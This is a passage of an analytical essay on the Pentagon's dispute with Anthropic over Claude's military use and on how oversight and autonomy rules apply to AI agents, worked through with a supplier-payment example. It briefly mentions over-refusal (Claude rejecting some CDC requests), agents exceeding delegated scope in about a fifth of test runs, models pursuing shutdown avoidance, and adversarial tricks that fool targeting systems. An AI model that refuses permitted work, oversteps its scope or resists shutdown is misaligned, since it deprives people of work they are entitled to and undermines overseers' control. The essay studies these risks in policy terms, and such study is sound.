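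The Pentagon's argument is strong on who should decide when to use force, and Amodei agreed that private companies don't make military decisions. The argument is weaker on reliability, because a manufacturer may know more than a commander about a rifle's tendency to jam, even if the commander has every legal right to fire it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do. He doesn't dispute that a company may decline the government's business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

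### Blacklisting and two court rulings

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

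Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he signed the formal designations under two different laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Michael had also written the memo that justified the designations, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, and presented evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government didn't rebut this, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the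 company.

The courts ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

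The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law behind the designation as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. Anthropic can't access a model once it is deployed, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not a contractor's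 open enforcement of its own restrictions.

The majority took seriously the prospect of an "overly constrained" model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. So the Pentagon was also worried about reliability, but it feared unwarranted refusals, while Anthropic feared that Claude would attack when it shouldn't. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude did reject some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But deleting a clause from a contract doesn't change how a model behaves. Lin noted that, on the government's own reasoning, Anthropic might have altered Claude secretly even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

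On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Neither ruling settled whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

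### From a summary to a strike

Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon covers only systems that take people out of the loop entirely. Claude could contribute to a strike in several ways that fall outside that definition.

An AI might summarise 200 intelligence reports for an analyst. A bad summary can do harm, especially if it leaves out the one report of families living in the building. But the analyst can read the originals, and other people still have to decide whether there is a target.

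Claude might instead score 1,000 buildings and list the 50 most likely to be weapons stores. An officer who examines the images and reports behind each score can still judge each building on the list and remove mistakes. But the ranking already determines which buildings get attention, and the officer may start to treat a high score as evidence.

If the system recommends 100 strikes an hour and one officer has to approve or reject each of them, the officer has 36 seconds per strike. If a proper check of the target and the people nearby takes ten minutes, the officer can check six strikes and has to trust the system on the other 94. If five of the 100 recommendations are wrong, the officer will on average check only 0.3 of them, so about 4.7 wrong strikes go ahead, compared with five if there were no officer. With the approval step, the system can therefore make errors only about 1.06 times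 as often as it could without it for the same harm.

Human judgment has therefore lost most of its influence even before the machine acts alone. The officer may still notice a glaring mistake, such as a target inside a friendly base, and having to approve each strike limits how many the system can carry out. But people who approve a stream of requests tend to let bad ones through even without such a tight deadline, as the tests of Claude Code suggested.

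In an unaided strike, a commander approves the mission but not the particular target. Like a car with no driver to correct it, the system has to be reliable enough by itself. Removing an approval that officers give in seconds adds little to the trust the job demands, though the change looks large in a contract. The required trust rises more at an earlier stage, when officers lose the time or the independent information they need to disagree.

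This makes both sides' public positions less clear than they sound. A ban on taking people out of the loop entirely and a promise to keep people involved would both allow a person to give approval within seconds. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might rest on what each side meant by "autonomous". The law doesn't settle the matter either. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that it is unresolved how soldiers can meet these duties when they use algorithms to help choose targets.

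Fox News reports that the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict, with humans making the final calls. But making a final call can involve an hour of study or just a single click. To estimate c, outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected, and how many of the approved ones were wrong. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with people's. These tests help measure the model's error rate, but not how many of its errors a hurried officer would catch.

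### The case for letting weapons decide

Speed is the best argument for autonomy. A hypersonic missile flies at least five times the speed of sound, so it covers 100 kilometres in about a minute or less. If the defenders need 30 seconds to intercept it and an officer needs 40 to understand the situation and approve, the missile gets through. A false alarm may only waste an interceptor, but it could be disastrous if the target is an airliner. People can also use their judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what the system may fire.

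Autonomy also helps when communications fail. If a drone needs human approval to act and has to turn back whenever it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio link.

Autonomous weapons might kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers do. Soldiers misidentify targets when they are tired, frightened or angry, while a machine can risk holding its fire because it has no life to protect. The fair comparison is with the human error rate, and Waymo's record shows that software can do better than people at a dangerous job. But Waymo needed many millions of miles to show this, on familiar streets among people who were mostly trying to avoid a crash. By the 3/n rule, showing that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 attacks would take about 30,000 realistic trials without an error, and the enemy might change tactics before the trials were finished.

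### The case against

A wrongful death can't be undone, so developers can't rely on retraining to correct mistakes as they appear. They may not even learn of a mistake, because a strike can destroy the evidence that would have revealed it.

Enemies also have reason to make the system err. Suppose a weapon mistakes one bus in 1,000 for a missile launcher during tests. An enemy who discovers that a certain tarpaulin on the roof causes the mistake can trigger it almost every time. The enemy could then make the attacker waste weapons on empty buses, or discredit the attacker by provoking a strike on a full one. The same trick would probably work on every copy of the software. An officer might be fooled too, but could become suspicious if launchers kept appearing outside the same school. Autonomy here raises propensity as well as exposure, because an error rate measured on ordinary buses is a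 poor guide to the error rate on disguised ones.

Mistakes could also escalate quickly. If two countries' weapons each return fire within ten seconds, one false alarm could lead to 30 exchanges in five minutes, before either government knew what started the fighting. Slower human decisions would give them time to discover the mistake.

These objections are weakest for missile defence, where delay can kill many people and humans can restrict what the system may shoot at. They are much stronger for a general-purpose model choosing which people to attack in a town. Targets are harder to identify there, the enemy can hide among civilians, and commanders can often wait for a better look.

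## Rules that tie permitted autonomy to risk

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon set a single limit, which ruled out weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Other rules cover work that is much more ordinary, and require stronger safeguards as the risk of a job rises.

Suppose a small firm lets an agent pay its suppliers for a month. The agent reads the firm's mail, checks each invoice against an order and sends the money from the firm's bank account. It pays about 200 invoices averaging $500, or roughly $100,000 in total. The firm could lose money to a common fraud in which someone poses as a supplier, gives new bank details and collects the next payment. Three existing rules and two proposals differ considerably on how much freedom this agent can have.

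### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), described it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy AI agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers both the agents a company builds and those it buys.

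Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes the four parts of Singapore's framework, under which companies should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly.

The risk assessment covers the severity of possible harm and its likelihood. Severity depends on the field of work, the data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent chooses its own steps and on how complex the task is. This resembles the distinction between exposure and propensity, except that autonomy also affects exposure, because people catch fewer errors when they look at fewer of the agent's steps.

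The framework doesn't treat the number of copies or the time an agent runs unattended as separate factors. A month-long job might count as complex if it has many connected steps, but processing 200 invoices is 200 simple tasks. The framework relies on limits and on tests of what an agent does, and it doesn't require evidence about the agent's aims.

Computer Weekly reports that the framework addresses unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so an owner who followed the framework would probably restrict the agent to known suppliers and personally approve unusual payments. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that the framework is only a best-practice guide, so the owner can decide how strict to be.

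### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its article on human oversight covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives examples of such systems from education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

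The EU AI Act's article on human oversight, as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, override it and bring the system to a safe stop. The guide notes that the article also names automation bias as a threat to effective oversight. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

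Article 14 doesn't mention how many copies of a system are running or how long each run lasts. Its phrase "context of use" is broad enough to include both, but a company could easily overlook them. The article also doesn't require evidence about a system's aims, though other parts of the Act require developers to test accuracy and robustness.

It is unclear how a company should prove that its oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, while an experiment could involve planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI research. Claude Code's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and oversight that weak could still pass a checklist.

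Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The supplier agent falls outside Article 14 on either timetable, because paying invoices is not on the high-risk list. The article adjusts oversight to autonomy only for systems that are already in scope because of their field of work. It therefore covers a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to consider, but not an agent that could empty a firm's bank account.

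### An agreed scope in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has a section on agents that carry out long tasks (OpenAI, 2025). Asking permission for every step would be impractical, so the agent and user first agree on a scope that sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask.

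In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes specific flights and dates, a hotel near the meetings, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings. It must then keep to the agreed scope, even if it thinks going further would help the user, and must ask if it needs more freedom.

OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a machine-readable form, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not start sub-agents or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly allow it. Sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey the same requests to stop.

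Within the agreed scope, the agent should minimize side effects such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files and gaining access to more data. It should prefer actions it can easily reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it may need to make a backup or do a trial run. When a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, the recommended response is to offer to archive them instead.

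The October 2025 version therefore covers autonomy, affordances, reversibility and duration. But it sets no maximum for the timer, so a month would be acceptable if the user agreed. It covers copies only when one agent starts another, so if 50 employees each approved a $4,000 scope, their agents could together spend $200,000 without any of them breaking the rules.

The Model Spec also bars models from pursuing goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power. But it doesn't require evidence that a model follows this instruction, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the document. In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their delegated scope in about a fifth of runs. Recording the scope would help with limits that software can enforce, such as a maximum cost, but less with limits written in ordinary language.

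OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found the two similar overall. A new passage bars models from getting around restrictions by delegating work or acting indirectly. But users can now override the rule on side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already agree to side effects when they set the scope.

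KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in the new version of the Model Spec that closely fits the supplier agent. In it, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed. If five of the 200 invoices have new details, the owner gets five questions instead of 200. The owner still has to check with the supplier by phone, using a number already on file, because the fraudster would confirm the new details by email.

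### Autonomy certificates

Under a proposal by Feng and colleagues, a company could have an outside body certify the highest of their five autonomy levels at which its agent may operate. That body could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company.

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. The developer would need a renewal to give the supplier agent a new tool for editing the firm's accounts, but apparently not to run it for a year instead of a month or in a thousand firms instead of one.

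Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through what they call an assisted evaluation:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, T, it counts as L5, the level at which the user only observes.
2. If it falls short, a person or another AI joins in as an L4 user would, by approving or rejecting actions.
3. The helper does more in each round, until the agent reaches T. The help it needed in that round determines its level.

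Suppose the supplier agent handles 91 per cent of test invoices correctly by itself and 96 per cent when somebody approves its payments. It is an L4 agent if T is 95 per cent and an L5 agent if T is 90 per cent. A certificate would therefore mean little to the owner without the value of T.

The test also measures how much help an agent needs, which is different from how much freedom is safe to give it. A more capable model may need no help and count as L5, even for a job where one mistake could bankrupt the firm. An agent that finishes its tasks by exceeding its authority would also score well, unless the scoring treats that as a failure. The proposal would require more outside evidence than the three existing rules, but that evidence concerns how the agent works with its user rather than the agent's goals. Feng and colleagues suggest including autonomy cases in broader safety cases, which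 might fill some of this gap.

### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face went further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and, at the next level, whether to keep going. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run new code beyond any limits people set in advance.

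Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. Access to several systems, for instance, creates new dangers, because an agent that can read private messages and post in public could reveal the messages to everyone. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. They accept less autonomous agents, as long as people keep some control.

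The argument is persuasive when other things are equal, but they often aren't. OpenAI's 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote far more than anyone could supervise, yet a proof checker made their mathematical mistakes nearly harmless. Feng and colleagues think careful development of L5 agents may be justified in closed environments, or where human involvement demonstrably worsens the results.

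A more serious objection is that partial autonomy with an inattentive supervisor can be worse than either full autonomy or none. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in, but that person was looking at a phone. The emergency braking would have been on if a person had been driving, and a company planning to remove the driver would have had to make the software brake reliably.

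The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose the agent makes four serious mistakes a month and a careful clerk makes two. An owner who approves the agent's payments out of habit might catch one in eight of its mistakes, leaving 3.5 a month. If the owner instead stops reviewing payments and installs software that blocks those to unfamiliar accounts, this might prevent three in four mistakes, leaving one. Half-hearted supervision would then result in more mistakes than using either the clerk or the software.

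But the owner could use both checks. If the two catch mistakes independently, about 0.9 mistakes a month would remain, slightly fewer than with the software alone. Inattentive supervision does harm mainly when people rely on it and leave out other safeguards, as Uber did. The objection is a good reason not to rely on a nominal supervisor alone, but it does little to justify removing one who costs little and occasionally catches a mistake.

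### Five answers for the supplier agent

The table applies each rule or proposal to the supplier agent.

| Rule or proposal | Can the agent pay suppliers for a month? | Does running time count? | Does the number of copies count? | Evidence about aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Yes, within limits the owner chooses | Only through complexity | Not separately | None required |
| Article 14 | The article doesn't apply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None required |
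| Model Spec | Yes, within an agreed scope, but it asks about changed bank details | Yes, through the October 2025 version's shutdown timer | Only for sub-agents | States which aims are allowed, but requires no evidence |
| Autonomy certificates | Yes, up to its certified level | No | No | Evidence about user involvement only |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Yes, unless it can write and run its own code without limits | Not separately | Not separately | Would not lift the ban |

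The last two rows define full autonomy differently. If the owner only reads the logs, Feng and colleagues would rate the agent L5, the highest level. Mitchell and colleagues would rank it below full autonomy as long as it can use only the payment tools somebody gave it, although their general argument would still favour keeping the owner involved. If the agent asks about changed bank details, Feng and colleagues would rate it L4, but Mitchell and colleagues would not change its rank.

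For one small firm, limits on what the agent can do are probably enough, even without evidence about its aims. If the bank allows payments only to accounts the owner has approved and caps the monthly total, even a badly misaligned agent can do little more than overpay known suppliers, who may well return the money. The owner should also limit the agent's email access in a similar way, since the agent could otherwise promise payments it can't make.

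The number of copies matters when a software company sells the same agent to 1,000 firms. A fraudster who finds a message that gets past one copy can send it to all of them. If each firm loses one $500 payment, the total is $500,000, though each owner sees only a small loss. An owner following Singapore's framework would assess only their own firm, and a scope under the Model Spec covers only one user's task. A certifier would be better able to notice the shared weakness because it would test the version that every firm uses, but it would have to consider the number of copies when deciding how thoroughly to test.
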